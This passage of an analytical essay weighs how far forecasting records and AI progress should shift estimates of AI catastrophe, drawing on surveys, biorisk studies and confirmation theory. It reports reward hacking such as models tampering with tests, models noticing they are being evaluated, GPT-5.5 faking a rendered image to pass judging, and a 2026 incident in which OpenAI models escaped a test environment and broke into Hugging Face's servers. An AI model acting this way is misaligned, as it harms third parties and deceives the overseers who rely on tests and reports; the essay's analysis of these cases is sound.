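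The forecasters made the opposite mistake on public concern, expecting more than three times as much as there was, even though they had a good sense of where benchmark scores were heading. This error is more relevant to catastrophe, because conditional risk depends on whether people notice the danger in time to act.

The survey questions most closely related to danger were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' riskiness. The median forecasts were 60 percent for a higher hacking rating and 65 percent for a higher autonomous action rating, and both ratings rose. The median forecast for a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30 percent, which Epoch AI counts as a miss because that rating also rose. That verdict is debatable because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote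 the next month that this question could no longer be resolved.

Epoch AI also compared respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. On the five benchmarks, people who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39 percent of the time. Given that figure and the number of respondents, any advantage for the early group is probably at most a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Nearly all respondents expected AI to transform the world within about fifteen years, and those who expected it soonest did not forecast noticeably better than the rest. The comparison provides little evidence about people who expect human-level AI after 2050, because hardly any took part.

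No published analysis appears to show whether the worried respondents forecast better than the others. Binksmith and colleagues collected each person's estimate of the risk and said that it would let them compare high-risk and low-risk respondents. They charted the two groups' forecasts in May 2025, but Epoch AI's account of the results gives accuracy by timeline, not by risk. Two well-known respondents did well, with Cotra finishing third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford 14th. Because scores are relative, Cotra could finish third despite having overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Even if both count as worried, their results are weak evidence, because three-quarters of the respondents were worried and two people picked at random would both be worried 56 percent of the time. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new round of the survey, which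 could supply the comparison.

### Biology, where the questions are closer to harm

Benchmark scores and company revenue are only distantly related to mass death, but two studies of biological risk covered abilities that could contribute to it fairly directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments.

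Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. By the experts' own numbers, this error about capability had led them to understate the danger by a factor of up to five. They also expected countermeasures to reduce the danger substantially. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

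Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested forecasters on a real experiment. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 AI models, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

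| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI models gave the novices no detectable help. The superforecasters predicted this result most accurately and the virologists least accurately, but the groups were small (30 superforecasters and 17 virologists) and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

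The same forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and the median among the 15 who had predicted the trial best was 0.18 percent. That difference is small compared with the spread of opinion, since the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. After the results came out, the median among those who answered again fell to 0.2 percent, and the median among the accurate 15 fell to 0.10 percent. Parry and colleagues ranked people on 12 questions, but all 12 came from the same study, so a person who happened to be pessimistic about novices could do well on many of them at once.

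The starting figure of 0.3 percent is odd because Williams and colleagues' experts had said the risk would be five times higher once AI matched the virologists. AI then did so, but a few months later a different group of forecasters still gave 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. People may not make the revisions they announce in advance, or they may have decided the virology test measured less than they had thought. The trial's result supports the second explanation, since models that could match virologists on the test did not make novices any better at lab work.

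These biology results also suggest why accuracy has no stable relationship with worry. People who think highly of AI's abilities tend to expect more from it on every test and to see more danger in it. The accurate forecasters will therefore tend to be the more worried ones when AI does better than most people expected, as it did on the XPT's benchmarks, and the calmer ones when it does worse, as in the laboratory trial. A correlation between accuracy and worry depends partly on whether AI exceeded or fell short of expectations in the period chosen for study, and a record built only from recent benchmarks will overstate the accuracy of worried forecasters.

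### Two kinds of proven forecaster

People with excellent general records also disagree about AI. A commenter on the XPT announcement noticed that Scott Alexander, after running a public forecasting contest in 2023, had singled out a few forecasters as showing strong signs of skill. They included the small forecasting team Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus, and possibly Wildeford. All three gave higher risks of AI catastrophe or extinction than the average XPT superforecaster. The commenter warned that this was a tiny sample of people who know one another, and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their views.

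In Hadshar's comparison of forecasts, Metaculus users gave a 1.9 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. They gave a 3.99 percent chance of an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity, less than twice the superforecasters' 2.13 percent. The definitions may not match exactly, and neither group has a tested record on questions like these.

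The XPT had many more forecasters than Samotsvety and paid them to take the long-range questions seriously. Samotsvety's members may know more about AI and have thought about the risk for longer, which could make their forecasts better informed. But people who find a danger alarming are also more likely to spend years thinking about it. Both groups have good general forecasting records, so we can't use those records to decide which group to believe.

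## Whether the success of scaling supports the case for danger

Since good forecasters disagree about catastrophe, an outsider might instead ask what AI's progress itself implies about the danger. Many worried forecasters believe both that general learning methods will produce very capable systems and that people will find such systems hard to control. Events since 2020 have supported the first claim, but this does not necessarily support the second.

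### A free ride for the second half

That conclusion faces what philosophers of science call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. On one traditional account, an observation confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis logically implies it. "All copper expands when heated" implies that a particular copper bar will expand when heated, so the bar's expansion confirms the hypothesis. But "all copper expands when heated, and Homer was a woman" implies the same thing about the bar, so the bar's expansion confirms that hypothesis too. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) describes the added claim as getting "a free confirmational ride".

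Treating confirmation as a rise in probability shrinks the problem without removing it. Hawthorne and Fitelson consider a hypothesis H, evidence E and an added claim X that makes E neither more nor less likely once we assume H. They show that if E raises the probability of H, it also raises the probability of the combination:

gain for "H and X" = P(X given H) × gain for H

The probability of H and X together grows by the same factor as the probability of H alone, but by fewer percentage points unless H makes X certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Theo Kuipers suggested that we can accept this kind of result because the evidence still does not change the probability of the added claim on its own, such as the claim that Homer was a woman in the copper bar example.

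Danger is more closely related to scaling than Homer is to copper, but Hawthorne and Fitelson's condition allows for that. X can be more likely if H is true, as long as adding X to H doesn't change how likely the evidence is. The AI case roughly meets this condition, because two people who both expect scaling to work will expect much the same benchmark scores, whatever they think about control.

### The update anyone can make

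Let S be the claim that scaling works, E the progress observed since 2020, and D a catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe disaster by 2100. If E bears on D only through S, then

change in P(D) = [P(D given S) − P(D given not S)] × change in P(S)

Suppose a reader in 2020 gave S a probability of 30 percent. She put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if scaling works and 5 percent if it doesn't, since weaker systems or some other method might still cause one. Her P(D) was 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 8 percent. Progress since then raises her probability of S to 90 percent, which requires evidence about 21 times as likely if scaling works as if it doesn't. Her P(D) rises to 14 percent. The increase of 6 percentage points is the difference between the two risks (0.10) times the rise in her probability of S (0.6).

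| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling works, catastrophe | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Scaling works, no catastrophe | 25.5% | 76.5% |
| Scaling fails, catastrophe | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Scaling fails, no catastrophe | 66.5% | 9.5% |

The probability that scaling works and ends in catastrophe has tripled, and so has the probability that scaling works without catastrophe. The odds between them are 15 to 85 in both columns, so the risk of catastrophe given that scaling works is still 15 percent. The success of scaling therefore doesn't favour people who expected scaling and danger over people who expected scaling and safety.

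As with the Olympiad result, a reader can make this revision without knowing who predicted the progress.

*Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) extends the problem to evidence that counts against a hypothesis, as in the last row of the table. The probability of "Scaling fails, and there is no catastrophe" has dropped to a seventh of its former value, but the whole drop comes from the first half of the claim. People who thought AI harmless can accept that scaling works and still believe there will be no catastrophe.

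The bracket in the formula can even be negative. Evidence can support a theory while counting against one of its consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a company reports higher revenue. The news gives some support to the claim that the company's whole industry is growing, which implies that a rival company is growing too. But the first company may have taken the rival's customers, so the same news can make the rival's growth less likely.

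A reader might likewise consider half-working AI more dangerous than AI that works well, because people will put it in charge of things it can't manage. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if scaling works and 10 percent if it fails. As her P(S) rises from 30 to 90 percent, her probability that scaling works and ends in catastrophe triples from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, but her overall P(D) falls from 8.5 to 5.5 percent.

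All of this assumes that progress is evidence about catastrophe only through S. This is reasonable for benchmark scores, but less so for everything else people have learned from the progress. How companies achieved it, and how their systems behaved along the way, may be direct evidence about control.

### Believers and doubters, worried and calm

People's stated views show that scaling and danger come apart in practice as well as in algebra.

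| | Worried about catastrophe | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scaling to work | Dario Amodei: 25 percent chance that things go very badly | Richard Sutton: AI should be welcomed with courage and pride |
| Doubted it | Gary Marcus: extinction at "maybe 3%", lesser catastrophe likely | Yann LeCun: doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

In 2025 Amodei, who had pushed for scaling at OpenAI, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios. He did not say by when.

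In a September 2025 interview, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that search and learning, the methods he had backed in *The Bitter Lesson*, had "totally won". He also admitted that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him, and he has doubts about large language models, so his good prediction was about general methods, not chatbots. He is not afraid of AI. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he blamed fear for calls to pause AI, align it with human goals or limit its computing power, and compared them with attempts to control people. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

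Yet Sutton also told Patel that humans will inevitably hand over to digital intelligence or to augmented humans. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Many people who fear AI would accept every step. Patel did too, but objected that a Russian in the 1900s who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton replied that we should try to make the future good but shouldn't feel entitled to control it. He thinks humanity's record is "far from perfect" and that most people have never had much influence over events.

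Some people count humanity's loss of control as "doom", and in that sense Sutton may think doom more likely than Amodei does. Sutton is calm largely because he doesn't regard losing control as a disaster. Giving his forecasts extra weight because he was right about search and learning could therefore raise the estimated probability of losing control, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how bad that would be.

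Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models. In December 2025 he was still arguing that they would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, and that "you can't really align them" (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He had written in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023) that there was plenty to worry about whether or not superintelligence was close.

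His numbers are modest, though. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, written in July 2025, Marcus says that two months earlier he had thought catastrophe likely but human extinction extremely unlikely, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He then raised his estimate for extinction to "maybe 3%", with no date, and remarked that this was still lower than most people in the industry would say. He raised it because of how Elon Musk and his company xAI had behaved, not because of benchmarks. xAI had failed to stop its Grok model from producing antisemitic and violent text, and Musk had said he would like to be alive to see what AI does even if it turned out badly. Marcus fears a reckless and powerful person with AI that is "not necessarily very smart". For him the two risks in the formula's bracket must therefore be fairly close together, so the success of scaling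 should hardly change his estimate.

LeCun, who doubts both claims, calls any estimate of doom a wild guess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, similarly calls such estimates a "gut feeling", according to Axios.

Four hand-picked people can show that a combination of views is possible, but not that it is common. In the XPT, the AI experts expected both faster progress and more danger than the superforecasters did. But this correlation may only reflect who enters the field, because expecting AI to be powerful and expecting it to be dangerous are each reasons to study it.

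### Taking strange conclusions seriously

The best argument for a closer link is that both predictions require similar reasoning. In 2015, expecting rapid progress in AI meant extrapolating a long way from thin evidence and accepting a conclusion that sounded like science fiction. Matthews now says this way of predicting the future worked "shockingly well". Believing in a catastrophe requires much the same willingness to extrapolate and accept strange conclusions. If that willingness helped people predict AI progress, perhaps it will also help them predict the danger.

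This argument has some force against one kind of doubter. Suppose a reader thinks the arguments for catastrophe by 2100 justify a probability of 15 percent if speculative arguments of that type are any good, and zero if they aren't. In 2015 she gave such arguments a 10 percent chance of being any good, so her probability of catastrophe was 1.5 percent. AI progress since then has persuaded her that sounding absurd is a weaker objection than she had thought, so she raises that chance to 30 percent, and her probability of catastrophe rises to 4.5 percent.

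But she had to supply the 15 percent herself, by judging the arguments. The success of scaling removes a bad reason for dismissing those arguments but doesn't make them stronger, so a reader who had already taken them seriously and found them weak has no reason to change their mind. Sutton's example also counts against the link. He extrapolated from seventy years of research, tolerated disagreeing with his field, and accepted a conclusion as strange as any in the literature on AI risk, and the same habits led him to tell people to be proud.

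### Predictions of danger that have come due

Theories of danger also imply predictions about existing systems, and these bear on conditional risk much more directly than benchmark scores do. One tradition in the philosophy of science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Francis Bacon, holds that an observation supports a theory only if it would have been unlikely had the theory been false. So it matters both who predicted a behaviour and whether people who reject the theory would have expected it too.

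Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using examples including a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision. By 2025, developers and outside testers were reporting that leading models sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the code.

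The prediction of reward hacking was right, and it is more relevant to the case for danger than a correct forecast of Olympiad gold because it concerned how AI systems behave rather than what they can do. But people could make it without a theory of catastrophe. Anyone familiar with schools that teach to the test would have expected something similar, and so would Marcus, who thinks these systems understand too little for anyone to align them. Reward hacking is strong evidence against the idea that a capable system will naturally do what its designers meant, but much weaker evidence against the view that cheating is an ordinary engineering fault that developers will learn to fix.

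Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an AI system might behave well while people could still switch it off. Cotra argued in a 2022 essay that models trained by reward would come to understand their training and do whatever earned a high rating. By 2025, models were remarking during some tests that the situation looked like a test. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treats this awareness as a symptom of something complex inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he calls "inherently very scary".

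The ability to recognize tests again has a more ordinary explanation. Language models learn from a vast amount of text, including text about AI tests, and many test scenarios are obviously artificial. A system that is good at spotting patterns will notice this, whether or not it then behaves differently. Bostrom and Cotra warned about what a system does once it knows it is being tested, so recognition alone doesn't confirm their warnings.

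But evaluation awareness does make safety tests less informative. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous model that can't recognise the test passes 50 percent of the time. The safe model is then 1.9 times as likely to pass. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.06. Good results will therefore be weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer than they used to be, even if no existing model is deceiving anyone.

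### The Hugging Face incident and its rival explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), OpenAI had told the models to use "complex attack paths" and had reduced their safeguards, because it believed the environment was isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

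This resembles what theorists of AI danger had described for years, a system that goes far beyond its permitted means to reach a narrow goal. OpenAI moved toward that reading, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially saw the event mainly as a security issue and later came to understand it as a case of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

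Many outsiders blamed people instead. Security specialists quoted by the Hungarian news site Origo in *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) thought the real failure was OpenAI's, because it had left a supposedly isolated environment with a route to the internet. Looking back after three months, Higgins (2026) concluded in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and that panicked commentators had accepted the industry's own story about its power. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun argued that OpenAI gains from calling its technology dangerous because investors take this to mean that it is powerful.

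Misconfiguration is a good explanation of how the models got out, but a less complete explanation of why they attacked Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told WVPE that the models seemed to have chosen the target themselves, and that he had never seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a cyber operation. Still, the models had been instructed to attack things, and an unsupervised attack by an AI agent did not surprise the security industry. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face, when it disclosed the breach, said it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. People could have made that forecast from the models' growing hacking skills alone.

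The two explanations are also less opposed than the argument over the word "rogue" suggests. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the system ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says, adding that its way out was to cheat. He means to make the incident sound less dramatic, but his account is close to the theory of reward hacking, which never required malice or rebellion. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer et al., 2026) warns that talk of rogue agents could thwart the official investigations by drawing attention away from management's decisions. That may well be right about responsibility, but a company can be wholly to blame for an accident whose mechanism the theorists of danger described correctly, and it is not reassuring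 that leading companies leave such gaps.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the incident might count for. Let T be the theory that capable systems will keep finding ways around their limits faster than developers learn to stop them. Suppose a reader gives T a probability of 30 percent, and puts the conditional risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 30 percent if T is true and 5 percent if it is false, or 12.5 percent overall. If she thinks an incident like this one was twice as likely to happen by mid-2026 if T is true, her probability for T rises to 46 percent and her conditional risk to 16.5 percent. If she thinks misconfiguration explains nearly everything, and that the incident was only 1.2 times as likely if T is true, her conditional risk rises to 13.5 percent. In both cases the incident raises her conditional risk, which the success of scaling did not change.

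Better evidence would come from cases where the rival explanations predict different things. If misconfiguration was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly and stop switching off safeguards. If T is true, they should become more frequent or more serious as models improve, and should also occur in ordinary use, where nobody has told the system to attack anything. A few years without such incidents would be evidence for misconfiguration, but weaker evidence if the models had become good at detecting when they were being watched.

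## What the sceptics of fast progress got wrong, and what follows for risk

Many people who doubted that AI would progress quickly also doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. Whether their mistakes about progress should count against their views on risk depends on what they were sceptical about. Some think AI's abilities will stall, and some that better benchmark scores won't make it useful. Others think businesses will adopt it slowly, or that it won't cause a catastrophe however capable it becomes. People often hold one of these opinions without the others. Marcus has predicted a stall for years but considers some kind of AI catastrophe likely, while many people who expect no stall aren't worried about catastrophe.

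### Claims that abilities would stall

In a 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. He made the claim more famously in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that predicting the next word is not the same as comprehension, and that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. "We may already be running into scaling limits", he wrote, citing results in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a spoonful of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the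 mixture and die.

The essay was badly wrong about what AI would soon be able to do. It criticised deep learning for still struggling with arithmetic, and three years later AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Marcus now describes the essay more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) he called it an essay about the limits of pure scaling. That is a fair description of part of it. The essay recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and ordinary program code, and Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from such tools, including code interpreters and automatic checking. But he also counted DeepMind's Go program as a hybrid because it combined a network with a conventional search. Under a definition that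 broad, he could claim almost any network attached to ordinary software as support for his view, just as Sutton could claim almost any system that uses a lot of chips. Someone who had relied on the essay in 2022 would have expected far less from the next four years than AI companies delivered.

Press coverage has not helped track whose predictions were right. In August 2025, after GPT-5's disappointing launch, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the backlash was validating Marcus. Nine months later, Marcus was writing to calm people who had panicked at how well the newest model did.

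In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun made a prediction specific enough to grade. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year. His general claim that language models are "an off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI has not been settled.

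François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a test for a stall in AI progress, which was more useful than predicting one. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid, so memorised knowledge is little help. GPT-3 scored zero, and for about five years larger language models barely improved on that. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 percent within the contest's cost limit and 88 percent with far more computation. Chollet promptly called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

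Chollet was right that just enlarging GPT-3 would not solve the ARC puzzles, but anyone who took the flat scores to mean that AI in general was stuck was wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released harder versions. On the third, the best like-for-like score rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to about 63 percent in September. Chollet would say AGI has been reached when nobody can any longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion he has not lost the argument, though scores on the third version are rising much faster than they did on the first.

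Forecasters who never said AI would hit a wall also underestimated progress, though less severely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

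A reader of that post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved. Each of the four leading models had previously solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Two lucky solutions would move the score by 13 points, so the result is weaker than "five years of progress in a few weeks" suggests. But the same thing nearly happened again in the spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of how long a software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR credited an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

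### Claims that benchmark gains would not mean usefulness

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up much better than his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. The 16-hour METR horizon that caused the panic in May was for 50 percent success. At 80 percent it was about 3 hours, and METR publishes nothing for 95 or 99 percent, where Marcus thinks the real difficulty lies. The difference matters whenever steps depend on one another. A system that succeeds at each task half the time will complete five in a row on about 3 percent of attempts, compared with 33 percent for a system that succeeds 80 percent of the time and 77 percent for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. A person who checks each result can correct many of these failures, which is why programmers get so much out of systems that nobody would leave unsupervised.

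The best direct test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built because they thought it was unclear how gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning translate into economic value. It uses real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. At the index's publication in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

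That was a strong result for the sceptics, but by July 2026 the figure had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase comes from a better set-up, including a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work, so the increase overstates how much the models themselves improved. In May Marcus had guessed that Mythos would score under 20 percent and perhaps under 10. The July results are for other models, but the best of them suggests that his guess of under 20 percent was right and that under 10 was too low.

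The Center's report also contains two findings that favour the sceptics. First, when the Center replaced the human judges with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.25 percent to 17.9 percent. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude untextured shape. To catch this, a judge has to open the project in professional software, which AI agents still do badly. An automatically graded benchmark can therefore exaggerate progress where the work is hardest to check. Second, success on these projects did not fall as the work took people longer, so a 16-hour time horizon in software doesn't show whether AI can do drawing or music work that takes a person 16 hours.

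Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, take a middle position on the index and two similar tests. They expect real usefulness to rise with scores, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, go further, arguing that people who announce AGI confuse benchmark performance, which companies can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Benchmarks have therefore made AI look more useful than it was at the time. The claim that the gains would never turn into useful work has held up less well, and a second rise like the one since October would refute it.

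### Claims that adoption would be slow

The fullest case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products and getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. So they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the laboratories make progress.

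The case of radiology supports the sceptics. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Nautilus noted in 2022 that no radiologist had yet lost a job to deep learning. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals have good reason to be careful when one error can kill a patient.

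Spending on AI is harder to reconcile with predictions of slow change. Even the respondents to AI Digest's survey, most of whom expected rapid progress, predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached in 2025. But revenue measures what customers pay, and a company can buy many subscriptions without reorganising its work. Eighteen months is also too short a time to judge a claim about decades.

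Narayanan and Kapoor gave critics one prediction to check: that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August 2026, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance would produce 93 percent of the time if the teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The prediction has held so far, because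 nobody has shown a clear AI lead, but the human advantage that made it look safe has disappeared.

### What a miss does to an estimate of risk

Readers cannot yet score the claim that capable AI will not be catastrophic, but they can ask why a given sceptic believed it and whether events have weakened that reason.

Three hypothetical people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 1 percent, for different reasons. Ann thinks highly capable AI is probably a long way off. She gives it a 5 percent chance of arriving by then, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Bella gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving by then, but only a 1.25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, because she thinks people will control it and adopt it gradually. Carl notes that no technology has ever caused human extinction or anything close to it, so he gives 95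 percent to the view that AI belongs with other technologies and 5 percent to the view that it is more like the arrival of a cleverer species. He thinks the risk would be 0.2 percent if the first view is right and 16 percent if the second is.

All three underestimated benchmark progress. Suppose that, having seen it, Ann now puts the chance of arrival at 50 percent and Bella puts it at 95 percent. Carl thinks such progress was twice as likely if AI resembles a new species as if it is an ordinary technology, so he raises his estimate from 5 percent to 9.5 percent.

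| | Reason for a low estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Capable AI is far off | 1% | 10% |
| Bella | People will control it and adopt it gradually | 1% | 1.2% |
| Carl | Technologies do not cause extinction | 1% | 1.7% |

Ann has to raise her estimate a lot, and if she stays at 1 percent we should suspect that distance was never her real reason. Bella should hardly change hers. Different evidence would count against her estimate, such as incidents in which companies lose control of their systems, or adoption so quick that institutions have no time to adapt. Carl's case is less clear. A technology that improves faster than nearly everyone expected is a little less like the technologies he compared it with, but railways and the internet also surprised people, so a factor of 2 may be generous.

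Actual sceptics give mixtures of these reasons. In 2023 Marcus told the news agency AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). In *p(doom)*, he added that Covid had killed only about one person in a thousand, and that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors somewhere. Olympiad medals don't affect those reasons. But he also gave the "time horizon" as one reason for worrying less about uncontrollable superintelligence than about mediocre AI in charge of important decisions. That part of his view resembles Ann's and should have changed.

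LeCun's calm about AI risk is more like Bella's. He thinks that the smartest party doesn't always dominate and that humans will keep setting the agenda for the machines they build. Marcus objects that this is circular, because everyone is trying to build a brilliant assistant with no wish to take over, and LeCun assumes they can, which is the point in dispute. The objection is a good one and has nothing to do with LeCun's mistake about tables, so a reader who wants to mark him down on risk should do it because his argument is circular.

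Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual adoption to give society time to find and fix failures, and they distinguish an AI system's capability from the power that people choose to give it. Their essay explicitly allows for fast progress on benchmarks, but rapid adoption in hospitals, courts and power grids would seriously weaken their argument.

It would be easier to tell these cases apart if people recorded beforehand what would change their minds, because it would then be harder to claim afterwards that timelines were never their main concern. METR (2025) tried a small version of this with the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and asked how much each result would change their forecasts of faster progress and of its effects on society.

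### "Basically no update"

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 for discounting superforecasters' views on AI risk much more heavily. He thinks that learning what they believe should be "basically no update" to a reader's own view. He gives four reasons that can justify deferring to someone.

1. They have a visibly good record in the very domain in question, because people who are excellent in one field often hold crazy views about the next.
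2. Their field selects strongly for true beliefs. A mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics deserves trust because mathematicians can check one another's work. The same trust would be misplaced in a philosopher or a psychologist.
3. Their arguments, when you can follow them, keep turning out to be right.
4. They are much cleverer than you and probably honest.

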